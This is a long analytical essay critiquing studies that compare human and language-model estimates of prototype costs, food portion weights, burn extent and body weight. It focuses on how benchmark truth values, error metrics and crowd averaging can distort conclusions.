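The participants worked in design or engineering and had 1 to 15 years of experience, 5.2 on average. For each design they saw a picture and a short description of the problem, the solution, the three main functions and, where the source stated them, the size and weight. They estimated each design's build cost in dollars and its performance on one measure, which differed between designs.

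| Design | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb-powered emergency light | $19.80 | 50 lumens |
| Portable ventilator | $310 | 750 ml/kg |
| 3D-printed titanium tube part | $130 | 162 N/mm |
| Small robot for swarm experiments | $14.05 | ±2 mm |
| Brass boat propeller | $2,000 | 82.7 N |
| Hood supplied with filtered air | $120 | 10 cubic feet per minute |
| Mobility aid that converts to a shopping trolley | $601.25 | 1.5 hours |
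| Research drone | $4,489.25 | 3,600 g |
| Electric go-kart | $1,500 | 60 km/h |
| Quadcopter with a plastic-pipe frame | $300 | 11 minutes |
| 3D-printed model rocket | $42.88 | 21.97 N |
| Solar tracker | $120 | 40% |

The researchers gave GPT-4o the same material in two set-ups. The plain model relied only on its training. The retrieval model could also draw on more than 20,000 projects from Instructables, a website where hobbyists publish instructions for things they have built. According to Yong and Camburn, each project includes a parts list and a cost breakdown. They asked each model the same question about each design 30 times, to match the 30 people.

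### The errors

| | People, single | People, pooled | Plain model, single | Plain model, pooled | Retrieval model, single | Retrieval model, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost error | 194% | 85% | 58% | 45% | 20% | 12% |
| Designs within 50% on cost | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Performance error | 385% | 211% | 109% | 86% | 33% | 22% |
| Designs within 50% on performance | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 |

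Each error is a percentage of the value that Yong and Camburn took as the true value. For the $300 quadcopter, an error of 194% would mean a typical miss of $582, and an error of 20% would mean a typical miss of $60. The single-answer errors are RMSEs over the 30 answers, and the pooled errors are supposed to describe the group as a whole. The researchers agreed among themselves to count a design as accurate if the error was within 50% of the true value. For the $1,500 go-kart, that allows a miss of $750 either way.

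The retrieval model came closest on 11 of the 12 designs for cost and on 11 of the 12 for performance. Its cost answers were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 8% of the true cost, compared with 49% for the plain model and 117% for the people.

Yong and Camburn tested these differences with an analysis of variance and got p-values of 0.003 or less. That test only shows that at least one of the three groups differs from the others, not that retrieval helped. The number of designs on which each group came closest is clearer evidence. If all three groups were equally likely to come closest on any design, the retrieval model would win 11 or more of the 12 designs about once in 21,000 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation for its lead.

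People did better in a third task, naming good and bad points about each design's usability. Software rated the answers by how similar their key words were to those in the documentation, and people scored 81.2 against 72.2 for the retrieval model. This is a loose measure of insight, because a judge can score well by using a word such as "portable" that suits almost any hand-held device.

### Documented values that nobody measured

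Yong and Camburn chose designs whose documentation gave a cost to build and a "targeted performance", and listed both as actual values. Four of the 12 designs closely match projects with published descriptions, so readers can check where their values came from.

The ventilator matches a machine developed as a term project at MIT and described in *Design and Prototyping of a Low-cost Portable Mechanical Ventilator* (Al Husseini, Lee et al., 2010). A motor-driven cam squeezes a breathing bag normally operated by hand, delivering up to about 750 ml of air per breath. The recommended volume for an adult is 6 to 8 ml per kilogram of body weight. Yong and Camburn's figure of 750 ml/kg seems to combine the machine's volume with the unit of the medical recommendation. At 750 ml/kg, a 70 kg patient would receive 52.5 litres per breath, about nine times what adult lungs can hold. An engineer who knew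 the recommendation and answered 7 ml/kg would have been 99% below Yong and Camburn's figure.

The machine cost $420 to build, and its designers expected it to cost less than $200 when made in bulk. Yong and Camburn give $310, halfway between those two figures, but do not explain it. Powelson (2010), in a thesis with the same title, describes a later version that delivers up to 900 ml and also gives the prototyping cost as $420. An estimate of $420 would be 35% above Yong and Camburn's figure.

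The other three designs match projects on Instructables itself: *The Ultimate PVC Quadcopter*, *Electric Microkart With Independent Suspension* and *Agile Eye Solar Tracker*.

| Design | Value used as truth | What the builders reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | $310; 750 ml/kg | $420; up to about 750 ml per breath |
| Quadcopter | $300; 11 minutes | About $300; around 11 minutes |
| Go-kart | $1,500; 60 km/h | Under $1,500; top speed of 40 mph (64 km/h) |
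| Solar tracker | $120; 40% | Materials estimated at €108.71; no 40% figure in the text |

The quadcopter's figures come from someone who built and flew it. The go-kart's are less reliable. Its builder aimed to spend less than $1,500 and, to meet a contest deadline, published the instructions before doing "any real testing". The students who made the solar tracker estimated the cost of materials from the prices of new parts, and called this an overestimate because they had used some second-hand ones. Their motors were too weak to move the tracker with its solar panels attached, so if the 40% figure means a gain in energy, they can't have measured it with this prototype.

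It is largely true that every judge faced the same true values and that the worst of these faults are small beside the gap between people and models. Changing the ventilator's cost from $310 to $420 could not turn a 194% error into a 58% one. The ventilator's performance figure can't explain the people's 385% error either, since an answer far below the stated value is never more than 100% off.

But the faults do matter for the smallest errors. The retrieval model's pooled cost error of 12% is smaller than the discrepancy in the ventilator's cost, and the solar tracker's true cost is itself an estimate. An error that small shows that the model can come close to the figures builders report, but its predictions may be further from what a test or receipts would show.

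### Test designs inside the database

The three Instructables projects raise a more serious problem, because the retrieval model searched a copy of that website's projects. If the copy included the quadcopter, the model could have found both answers. The search would have been easy, since the description with the picture named the project and the type of pipe in its frame. The go-kart's description repeated the exact lengths of its suspension arms.

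Yong and Camburn do not say whether they removed the test designs from the database. They took its projects from three of the site's categories (circuits, workshop and craft) but do not list the projects, so a reader can't tell whether the three test designs were included. They thank the contributors on Instructables among the owners of the design projects.

A leak confined to these three designs would leave most of the retrieval model's advantage in place. Suppose the overall error is the average across the 12 designs and the retrieval model got these three exactly right by copying. The average cost error of its single answers on the other nine would then be 27% rather than 20%, still less than half the plain model's 58%. Even if the one design that the retrieval model lost was among those nine, it would have won eight of nine, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about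 once in 50 tries.

More of the test designs could be in the database, though, and a hobby site may have a copy of a design from a research paper, or a similar one. The retrieval model's answers varied little, which could be due to copying or to the model repeatedly finding the same few similar projects.

Finding similar projects could be seen as the purpose of the method, and it is a good reason to use the tool, since a designer who wants to build a go-kart benefits from seeing other people's go-karts. But the method was proposed for new ideas, which have no matching project to find. An easy way to test whether it works without a match would be to remove the 12 designs and any copies from the database and ask the same questions again.

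Even without a leak, the retrieval model had information that the people lacked. Yong and Camburn attribute its accuracy to the cost data in the database. Thirty engineers might have done much better with the same search tool and an hour to use it, but nobody tested this. The comparison between people and the plain model is more equal, since neither had the database. The plain model may have read the Instructables pages during training, but its estimates for four of the 12 costs were off by more than half, so it was not simply reproducing them.

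### Different ideas of what the question meant

Some participants mistook the model rocket for a real space rocket, even though the description gave its dimensions. Their estimates of cost and performance were far too high.

A single guess can dominate the whole result. Suppose one person priced the $42.88 rocket at $5,000 and the other 29 got it exactly right. The RMSE for the rocket would be about 2,100%. Averaged over 12 designs, that one guess would add 176 percentage points to the overall error, which Yong and Camburn report as 194%. (Nobody can have entered the price of an actual space rocket, unless the researchers removed the answer or combined the designs in some other way. One guess of a million dollars would have produced an overall error of more than 35,000%.)

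The tolerance rule is just as sensitive. If 29 people gave the exact cost of a design and one person guessed 3.8 times the cost, the group's RMSE would exceed 50% and the design would count as a failure. The people's score of 0 out of 12 therefore shows only that at least one person was far off on each design. The pooled score of 4 out of 12 is better evidence of a general weakness, because one wild guess affects the mean absolute error much less.

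The word "cost" may have caused a less obvious misunderstanding. The true values are mostly what a hobbyist or student paid for parts, excluding labour. They are also low because many of the builders were trying to make something unusually cheap. Al Husseini and colleagues put the price of gas-powered portable ventilators at $700 to $1,000 and that of a full hospital machine at up to $30,000. A professional who answered $1,000, thinking of the cheapest commercial product, would have been 223% too high. The students who built the solar tracker found that commercial trackers with a panel sold for $1,500 to $2,000. The true value was $120, so an answer of $1,500 would have been 1,150% too high.

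Retrieval would help with this problem. A model given five parts lists from hobby projects will interpret "cost" as the cost of parts, while an engineer who prices products for a living may well estimate the cost of a finished item. Some of the retrieval model's lead probably came from parts lists that indicated which kind of cost the researchers meant.

In the paper's defense, misreading a question is a real source of human error, and clients of engineering firms pay for it too. The models did not make errors of that size when given the same design description. But an engineer at work can ask what the client means, and a survey participant can't. A rerun could score the median person instead, or ask participants what they think the device is before they price it.

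### Pooled answers and a change of measure

Yong and Camburn conclude that asking a model repeatedly and averaging its answers gives significantly more accurate results. The errors they report can't support this, because they scored single answers by RMSE and averaged answers by mean absolute error. Mean absolute error is never larger than RMSE on the same answers, so the averaged answers could score better even if averaging didn't help.

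The switch from RMSE to mean absolute error could account for almost all of the plain model's improvement with pooling. When errors are normally distributed around the true value, the mean absolute error is about 80% of the RMSE. The plain model's single-answer RMSEs of 58% on cost and 109% on performance would then correspond to mean absolute errors of about 46% and 87%, close to the reported pooled errors of 45% and 86%.

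Both the retrieval model's errors and the people's fell by more than this. A larger drop can also happen without averaging if a few answers are much worse than the others, as they were for the rocket.

The spread of the answers supports the same conclusion. The plain model's performance estimates have an RMSE of 109% and a standard deviation of 109%. An RMSE combines the scatter of the answers with the error of their average, so if both figures are percentages of the true value, the average of the 30 answers must have been fairly close to the truth, not 86% away from it. Real averaging might therefore have helped the plain model considerably more than the paper reports. The human figures are harder to interpret because the standard deviation for the same 30 people is 117% for single cost estimates and 64% for pooled ones, and Yong and Camburn do not explain the difference.

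The plots show where each group's average fell on each design, and publishing the errors of those averages would take an afternoon. Until those errors are published, only judges scored by the same measure can safely be compared. The retrieval model did better than the plain model, and the plain model did better than people, on both single and pooled answers.

### Do people overestimate performance?

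Yong and Camburn found that the people tended to predict better performance than the devices achieved, and attributed this to engineers' habit of building in a safety margin for imperfect manufacturing and rough conditions of use.

An underestimate can be off by at most 100%, so an RMSE of 385% means that some people guessed several times too high. It doesn't show that most people overestimated, because a handful who were thinking of a space rocket could have produced much of the error.

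A safety margin is also too small to explain the errors. An engineer who doubled every figure to be safe would be 100% too high, but the average error was nearly 400%. Different ideas of how people would use the device account for larger errors. Yong and Camburn give the example of the hand-held light, for which 30 to 50 lumens is enough in a power cut and 300 to 500 lumens is more useful on a campsite. The true value was 50 lumens. Someone who imagined a campsite and answered 300 would be 500% too high, while someone who imagined a power cut and answered 30 would be only 40% too low. If half the participants imagined a campsite and half imagined a power cut, the group would seem to overestimate strongly, even though nobody had added a safety margin.

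No one in the experiment gave both the performance they expected from the prototype and the performance they would design for. Asking each engineer for both would separate these explanations. If the safety margin is responsible, the first number should be close to the truth and the second should be higher.

### A hairdryer nozzle built and measured

Yong and Camburn also built a design that the retrieval model had suggested. They chose the nozzle attachment for the Supersonic hairdryer made by Dyson, which supported the research. Such attachments restrict airflow and can whistle. The researchers showed the model a picture of the existing nozzle and asked how to improve it.

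The model proposed adding thin internal vanes to guide the air, with three or four in the main channel and six to eight near the outlet. It predicted that they would improve airflow by 10 to 15% and reduce noise by 6 to 12%. The team built the new nozzle and compared it with the original and with a design from Autodesk's generative design software, which searches for a shape that meets set targets. They measured air speed and sound at five distances from 5 to 25 cm, with three runs at each.

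| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in airflow | 10 to 15% | 10% |
| Reduction in noise | 6 to 12% | 3% |

Nobody had made this nozzle before, so its measured performance can't have been in the database or the training data. In that respect it is a better test than the 12 designs. The results were mixed. The airflow gain averaged 10% over the five distances, which was the bottom of the predicted range. At 5 cm, where the air was fastest, the speed rose by only 5%, from 11.8 to 12.4 metres per second.

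The model predicted that noise would fall by 6 to 12%, but the measured drop was 3%. A forecast of no change would have been closer than the 9% midpoint of the model's range, missing by three percentage points instead of six. Percentages also describe noise poorly, because the decibel scale is logarithmic. A 3% drop from the original nozzle's average of 77.3 decibels is about 2.3 decibels, which cuts sound power by roughly 40%. The predicted drop would have cut it by about 65 to 88%.

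Yong and Camburn write in their abstract that the model's nozzle outperformed the other two. This was true of airflow, where the generative design reached only 10.2 metres per second at 5 cm. But the generative design was the quietest of the three, averaging 74.7 decibels.

The experiment can't show whether the model forecasts better than an engineer, because no engineer made a forecast. The model also gave ranges for the size of the vanes, so the researchers had to choose the exact dimensions themselves. Both predictions leaned towards overestimating the improvement. Two predictions for one nozzle are very little evidence, but a company that uses a model both to propose a change and to predict its benefit should expect the prediction to be optimistic, as it would with a keen designer.

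### Software: estimates with no measured outcome

Software teams produce a huge number of effort estimates, but many are hard to use in a larger test because they are in story points, which *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a relative and unitless measure of effort. Developers assign story points by judgement, often in a group exercise called Planning Poker, in which each person privately picks a numbered card and everyone then compares and discusses the numbers.

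Story points can't be measured independently of the people who assign them, so a study that scores a language model against a team's points measures how well the model agrees with the team. Suppose a team gives five points each to two tasks, and one takes 15 hours while the other takes 60. A model that also answers five both times gets a perfect score while repeating the team's mistake. Such a score can't show that the model estimates better than the team, because the study treats the team's estimates as the correct answers.

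A model that agrees with the team can still be useful if it saves a long meeting. The 2026 study concludes that language models are a promising, low-cost alternative for such estimates, particularly where little past data exists. It also explores a task that is easier for both people and models: deciding which of two tasks needs more effort. Earlier machine-learning models that learned from such comparisons did about as well as those that learned from story points, and people could supply the comparisons with much less work.

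*An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (Bui, Dam and Hoda, 2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents propose estimates, explain them and discuss them with the developers until everyone agrees. The practitioners who tried it were overwhelmingly positive, which is encouraging for adoption but is not evidence of accuracy. The discussion also makes it harder to compare the developers' estimates with the model's afterwards, because the two are no longer independent.

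The hours that developers log are the obvious replacement for story points, but the estimate can influence them. A team that has promised a feature in 40 hours may drop half of it to finish on time, which makes the estimate look exactly right. A model's estimate of 70 hours for the full feature would then look 75% too high, though it may have been correct for the job described. A fair test requires checking that the team delivered the work that was estimated, and keeping the model's estimate from the team until the work is done. Estimates are less likely to influence the cost of a prototype, as long as the builder buys everything on the parts list.

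### Construction and manufacturing: the winning bid

Construction cost estimates can be compared with what the building actually cost. *Evaluating the Potential of AI Chat Bots for Construction Estimating* argues that chatbots could help contractors price jobs faster and so compete better, but that their accuracy needs testing before the industry relies on them for bids.

Comparing a chatbot's total with a professional estimator's total measures only their agreement, as with story points. The final cost is a better benchmark, but contractors know it only for the jobs they won, and they tend to win the jobs they priced too low.

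Suppose five contractors estimate a building that will cost $1 million. Their estimates are $900,000, $950,000, $1 million, $1.05 million and $1.1 million, so on average they are exactly right. All five add the same profit margin, so the contractor who estimated $900,000 wins the job, and that is the only estimate anyone can compare with a contractor's records of what the building cost. A chatbot that answered $1 million for every such building would seem clearly better than human estimators, although it had only matched their average. Researchers can correct for this by scoring the model against all the bids for a job, including the losing ones, which public clients often publish.

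Final costs also include changes made during construction. If the client adds a floor halfway through, the bill will be higher than the original estimators could have foreseen, so the language model and the human estimators should either be judged against a corrected cost or be given the new drawings. Manufacturers who buy parts from outside suppliers have the same problem with winning quotes, but they know what every batch of their own parts cost, whichever estimate was closest. Those records would also let them fit a simple formula to past batches, which is the first baseline that a language model and an experienced estimator should both have to beat.

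## Estimating weights and portions from photographs

Meals are a cleaner test than prototypes with uncertain costs because a kitchen scale can measure what a plate of food weighs. The estimates also matter in daily life, since people with type 1 diabetes set their insulin dose by the carbohydrate in a meal. Few of them want to weigh all their food, and taking a photograph would be much easier if a person or a model could estimate the weight from it.

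### The same meals in three sizes

O'Hara, Kent and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs*, photographed 38 meals typical of what adults in Ireland eat. They photographed each meal in a small, a medium and a large portion, for a total of 114 photographs. They weighed every food and took its nutrients from a standard food table. They then asked ChatGPT-4 once per photograph to identify the foods and estimate their weights and the meal's nutrients.

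| Portion | Actual mean weight | Estimated mean weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 408 g | 431 g | +5% |
| Medium | 581 g | 426 g | −27% |
| Large | 798 g | 530 g | −34% |

The model found most of the foods (463 of 547) but underestimated the weight of 87 of the 114 meals. The large meals weighed nearly twice as much as the small ones, but the model's estimates for them were only 23% higher.

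Compression alone would leave the overall average about right, but the model's average estimate was 462 grams, against a true average of 596. O'Hara and colleagues suspect that the model had learned official portion sizes, which tend to be smaller than what people eat. For example, guidelines in various countries recommend 50 to 250 grams of potatoes, while the photographs showed 180 to 360. The procedure may also have contributed, because the researchers put all the small meals in one chat and all the large ones in another, so the model could not compare two sizes of the same meal.

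The median energy estimate was 525 kcal, compared with an actual median of 524.5. The weight estimates were much too low, so the model probably also assumed too many calories per gram, and the two errors cancelled. The energy estimate for a single meal was typically off by 27%.

### What agreement among dietitians measures

Seven dietitians estimated energy, protein and carbohydrate for the 38 medium portions. They had to answer quickly without looking anything up, and only one of them used photographs for this at work. The known values were on file, but the researchers did not score the dietitians against them. They calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC) across eight judges, the seven dietitians plus ChatGPT:

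ICC = variance between meals ÷ (variance between meals + variance between judges + remaining variance)

The variance between judges is large when some judges generally give higher figures than others. The remaining variance covers disagreements about particular meals. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if the judges all agree on every meal, and it approaches 0 as their disagreements become much larger than the differences between meals. The ICC was 0.56 for energy, 0.67 for protein and 0.31 for carbohydrate.

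This formula does not use the true values. Suppose three meals contain 400, 600 and 800 kcal, and two dietitians both answer 300, 450 and 600. Their ICC is a perfect 1, although both are 25% too low on every meal. If instead one dietitian is exactly right and the other is always 100 kcal too low, the average error falls from 150 kcal to 50, but the ICC drops to 0.89. If the meals contained 580, 600 and 620 kcal, this second pair's ICC would be 0.07, because the meals hardly differ.

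O'Hara and colleagues found that the ICCs barely changed when they left ChatGPT out, so the model differed from the dietitians about as much as the dietitians differed from one another. This could happen whether all eight were accurate or inaccurate. But disagreement does prove some error. If two people estimate the same meal at 40 and 80 grams of carbohydrate, they must miss by at least 20 grams on average, so the ICC of 0.31 for carbohydrate is a bad sign for the group's accuracy, whoever was closest.

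*Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026) compared four chatbots' carbohydrate estimates with values that clinicians had worked out for 124 meals. Only ChatGPT came within the study's 5% margin. Treating the clinicians' figures as the truth has the same weakness as scoring a model against a team's story points.

### Three models and 52 plates

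*Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 on 52 photographs of weighed food. Every picture showed the same kind of plate from the same angle, with a knife and fork for scale.

| Model | Mean percentage error, weight | Average signed error | Slope of estimates on true weights | Slope of true weights on estimates |
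|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | +7.5 g | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | +6.1 g | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | +64.6 g | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Two of the models had almost no bias on average, but their estimates rose by only about 70 grams for every extra 100 grams on the plate, so they tended to overestimate small portions and underestimate large ones. GPT-4o estimated a large lentil curry at 255 grams when it weighed 480.

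The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the reported correlations because the product of the two slopes equals the squared correlation. When GPT-4o's estimate was 100 grams higher, the food weighed 88 grams more on average, so stretching the estimates to undo their compression would have made them worse. GPT-4o's estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the true weights. At that correlation, the estimates of a judge who allows properly for uncertainty should rise by about 59 grams for every 100 grams of true weight. GPT-4o's estimates were slightly less compressed than that.

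But this defence holds only across the whole set of plates. An athlete who eats large portions every day would get an estimate that is too low every day, so averaging a week of logs would not remove the error.

Some of the compression came from the set-up. When Fridolfsson and colleagues first tried short prompts, the models fell back on typical servings and didn't distinguish the portion sizes, so they added an instruction to the final prompt to compare the food with other objects in the picture. The vegetables were always nearest the camera and hid more of the rice or pasta behind them as portions grew. A prompt can also change what a model treats as a typical serving. Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026) found in *A Japanese-Dietitian Prompt Systematically Shifts Portion Estimates in LLM-Based Nutrient Estimation* that telling models to act as a Japanese dietitian changed their portion estimates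 in a consistent direction.

Misidentified food distorted the nutrient estimates more. Claude mistook scrambled eggs for pasta in one photograph and overestimated the carbohydrate by 1,788%. If all 52 photographs counted equally, that one mistake accounts for about 34 percentage points of Claude's 73% average error on carbohydrate.

No people took part in this test. Fridolfsson and colleagues call the two better models comparable to traditional self-reports, which are off by 20 to 50% on energy intake. But people keeping a food diary must record everything they eat, which is a different task from judging one plate.

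### What the photograph leaves out

Weight grows with the cube of length. A judge who overestimates each dimension of a potato by 10% will overestimate its weight by 33%, and a 20% error in each dimension leads to a 73% error in weight. Such mistakes are hard to avoid without an object of known size in the picture. *OmniFood-Bench* (2026) suggests that models can't tell a cherry tomato from an ordinary one by sight alone, and reports that even the best models had trouble getting below a 50% error on packaged food.

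Ranking portions by weight is much easier than estimating their weights. *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (2026) describes an image model trained on weighed cafeteria dishes and tested on other people's photographs. The model still ranked portions of an unfamiliar food correctly, but its gram estimates were off by a different factor for each food. Counting the food pixels ranked the portions just as well.

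Height is also hard to judge from a photograph. Seen from above, a layer of rice 2 cm deep looks much like one 4 cm deep that covers the same area and weighs twice as much. Liao and Li (2026), in *Geometry-Enhanced Portion Estimation for Multimodal LLMs*, call a single view "fundamentally ambiguous" for this reason, and found that their system consistently underestimated the heaviest portions. In *Nutrition5k*, Thames, Karpur and colleagues (2021) found that their image network's estimates of a dish's weight were off by 38 grams on average from the picture alone, and by 29 grams with a volume estimate from a depth camera. A similar network predicted calories per gram to within 9.5%, but total calories only to within 26%, so portion size was the larger source of error.

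Some ingredients don't show in a photograph, such as a tablespoon of oil, which adds about 120 kcal and soaks into the food. The dietitians told O'Hara and colleagues that information about cooking methods, sandwich fillings and the type of milk would improve their estimates, and ChatGPT's answers had included similar caveats. Models also sometimes report food that isn't there. In Diabettech's *I asked AI to count my carbs 27000 times*, Gemini 3.1 Pro added deli meat to a cheese sandwich in 17% of its answers.

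### Compression when the weight is known

If missing information explained all the compression, telling the model the weight would remove it. Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026) tested this in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, using seven models with publicly available parameters. Without photographs, the models estimated the calories in 168 foods at nine stated weights, from a quarter of a default serving to four times that amount.

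A portion's calories are proportional to its weight. Riccio and colleagues tested whether the models' estimates were too by measuring their elasticity, which is 1 for proportional estimates. At an elasticity of 0.7, doubling the weight raises the estimate by only 62%. Three models came close to 1, and the other four ranged from 0.55 to 0.71. Those four estimated 1.5 to 2.3 times the true calories for the smallest portions and 0.66 to 0.80 times for the largest. Their estimates for the default serving were at most 10% too high on average, so a test on ordinary portions would have missed the problem.

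The four models had enough information to give better estimates. When asked for the calories per 100 grams, they were typically off by 11 to 21%, and multiplying those answers by the weight in code greatly reduced the errors at the extreme portions. Uncertainty about the portion can't explain this compression, because the prompt stated the weight and the models nearly always repeated it correctly. Their estimates for the whole portion mostly fell between the calories of a remembered serving and the correct product of weight and calories per gram.

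Prompt wording also mattered here. Qwen3.5's estimates were nearly proportional with a food-logging prompt (0.98), but the figure fell to 0.70 with a plain question. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the compression. The study did not cover the commercial models behind many food apps, so it is unclear how much they share this problem.

People also compress their estimates in dietary recalls, over-reporting small intakes and under-reporting large ones, a pattern nutrition researchers call the flat-slope syndrome. In *Development and validation of a photographic food atlas for portion size estimation*, participants in Singapore matched portions to a series of four photographs. They were right 97% of the time for the small portion and 42% for the extra-large one. Using four photographs builds in some compression, since anyone who misjudges the largest portion can only choose a smaller one.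 But the same limit applies to the smallest portion, where mistakes were rare.

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, tested newer models on a question that can be answered from the photograph alone. In July 2026 they asked three models what share of each of 153 pictures was burned skin, and checked the estimates against pixel counts from expert-guided outlines. The slope of estimated against true shares was 0.76 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.58 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.65 for Claude Fable 5. All three models overestimated small burns and underestimated large ones.

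Doctors judging burns did not show this pattern. *Multimodal large language model versus emergency physicians for burn assessment* (Aykut, Karayıl and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with 18 emergency physicians at estimating the share of body surface burned. Güler and colleagues report a slope of 0.71 for the model and 1.01 for the physicians, whose estimates also followed the reference much more closely. The reference was an expert panel's judgement, so part of the physicians' advantage may be that they learned to size burns the same way the panel did.

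### People and models against the scale

Few studies compare people's estimates with the weighed food, and most of those are small. Thames and colleagues showed photographs of ten simple dishes to 16 amateurs and 4 nutritionists, and told them as a reference that an average mobile phone weighs 113 grams. The amateurs' estimates of total weight were off by 53% on average, and the nutritionists' by 41%. With so few nutritionists and dishes, the gap between the groups is uncertain, but both made large errors on dishes chosen to be easy.

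Liao and Li tested newer models on 100 harder dishes from the same collection in July 2026. The models' average error per food ranged from 24 grams for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 36 grams for Claude Opus 4.8, or 35 to 53% of the average food's weight. The human percentages were similar, but the two studies calculated them differently. The human test averaged the percentage errors, while the model test divided the average error by the average weight. If a judge misses a 50-gram dish and a 450-gram dish by 50 grams each, the first method gives 56% and the second gives 20%. The model scores also left out foods that the models failed to identify, which made up about 30 to 40% of the weight. The collection has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on it.

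*Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images* (Isobe, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) directly compared the nutrient estimates that ten dietitians and ten AI tools made from photographs of 15 weighed Japanese hospital meals. It reported detailed results for the three best tools.

| Judge | Average miss on energy | Meals within 10% on energy | Mean fat estimate (actual 13.0 g) |
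|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dietitians, pooled | 22 kcal | 87% | 14.7 g |
| ChatGPT-4o | 39 kcal | 73% | 19.8 g |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 kcal | 60% | 17.4 g |
| Foodita, a diet app | 49 kcal | 47% | 17.8 g |

The dietitians did best, but their row is a crowd estimate, an advantage the tools did not have. The language models were also about two years old by then. A bigger weakness is that the meals were nearly identical in energy, averaging 605 kcal with a standard deviation of 26.5. If the meals follow a bell curve, guessing the hospital's target of 600 kcal every time, without looking at the photographs, would have missed by about 21 kcal on average, and no judge in the table clearly did better.

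Some of the other figures can't be right. Isobe and colleagues report that ChatGPT underestimated carbohydrates by 11.9 grams on average, with a mean absolute error of 6.8 grams, but a mean absolute error can't be smaller than the size of the average signed error. The published numbers are best treated as approximate.

The errors in the fat estimates are consistent with fat being hard to see in a photograph. Isobe and colleagues suggest that the tools assumed standard recipes, which use more fat than hospital cooking. Four photo apps instead underestimated meals from a research kitchen at the US National Institutes of Health, where staff weigh every ingredient. HealthDay's *How Accurate Are Photo-Based Calorie Apps* reports that their estimates were on average 250 to 345 kcal too low, and about 30 grams too low for fat. The meals were rich, averaging 918 kcal. Assuming an ordinary recipe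 would produce both errors, since such a recipe has more fat than lean food and less than rich food. However, Epocrates notes that two of the apps were more accurate on the higher-calorie meals, which doesn't fit this explanation.

The most favourable result for models comes from everyday meals. *Customized multimodal Diabot GPT-4o enhances accuracy* covers 714 photographs from 57 young adults who also weighed their food, and finds GPT-4o's portion sizes accurate to within 10 to 15%. People mostly serve themselves ordinary amounts, so guessing a typical serving causes smaller errors with these meals than in a test with deliberately large plates. An average can also be accurate when individual estimates are far off. In *Development of an open-access food atlas with nutrient composition and recipes*, Argentine participants choosing portions from photographs were 1.3 grams too low on average,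 but individual choices typically ranged from 33 grams too low to 31 too high.

### Body weight

Emergency staff often have to guess a patient's weight because many drug doses depend on it and very sick patients can't stand on a scale. In *The Accuracy of Visual Estimation of Body Weight in the ED*, Anglemyer, Hernandez and colleagues compared estimates for 394 stable adults and counted how often each group of estimators was wrong by more than 20%.

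| Who estimated | Errors above 20% |
|---|---|
| The patients themselves | 1.5% |
| Resident physicians | 13.4% |
| Attending physicians | 14.7% |
| Nurses | 15.9% |
| Paramedics | 17.4% |

The staff groups were about equally accurate, and senior doctors did no better than junior ones. The patients were far more accurate, presumably because most had seen their weight on a scale. Asking the patient is therefore the baseline for judging other methods whenever the patient can answer.

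When the patient can't, hospitals can estimate weight with equations. *Weight estimation in people aged 65 years and over* checked three equations against the measured weights of hospital patients. For men, the first had an ICC of about 0.77 for consistency, which ignores a constant error, but only about 0.50 for absolute agreement, because it systematically underestimated their weights. The type of ICC therefore matters. Here the ICC does measure accuracy, because it compares the estimates with weights from a scale. The equations also had larger errors for heavier patients.

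No published study seems to have tested language models in this way. The closest recent work is on purpose-built software, such as the app in *A Novel Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Application for Pediatric Weight Estimation*, which combines a photograph of a child with age, sex and a medical technician's judgement of body type. Anglemyer and colleagues' design would work well for testing a language model. Researchers could give the model one photograph of each patient beside an object of known length, then check the estimates from the model, the staff and the patient against the same scale.

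## Averaging many answers from language models

Yong and Camburn averaged 30 answers to each question about a prototype, hoping the average would be more accurate than a single answer, as it usually is with human crowds. The gain depends on whether the answers are wrong in different ways. Answers from one model all come from the same training, so they may share more errors than answers from people with different experiences.

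### Marbles, car sales and an election

*Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies in which people and models estimated the same physical quantities. They estimated how many marbles, M&Ms or US quarters would fill each of five containers, such as a shot glass or an Altoids tin. The researchers measured each true number three times and took the median. Ten models, the newest from 2024, answered each of the 15 questions 30 times, reasoning step by step. A crowd of 230 students answered the same questions, but the researchers kept only the answers of those who knew both the object and the container well, about 65 per question.

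One study compared four ways of turning a model's answers into one figure. Two were the median and the mean of 30 answers. The third, self-consistency, takes the most common of the 30. It suits problems with one exact solution, because different correct lines of reasoning end at the same number. The fourth, greedy decoding, sets the temperature to zero and uses the single resulting answer.

| Marbles questions | Median | Self-consistency | Mean | Greedy decoding |
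|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 | 1,155 | 10,005 | 1,593 |

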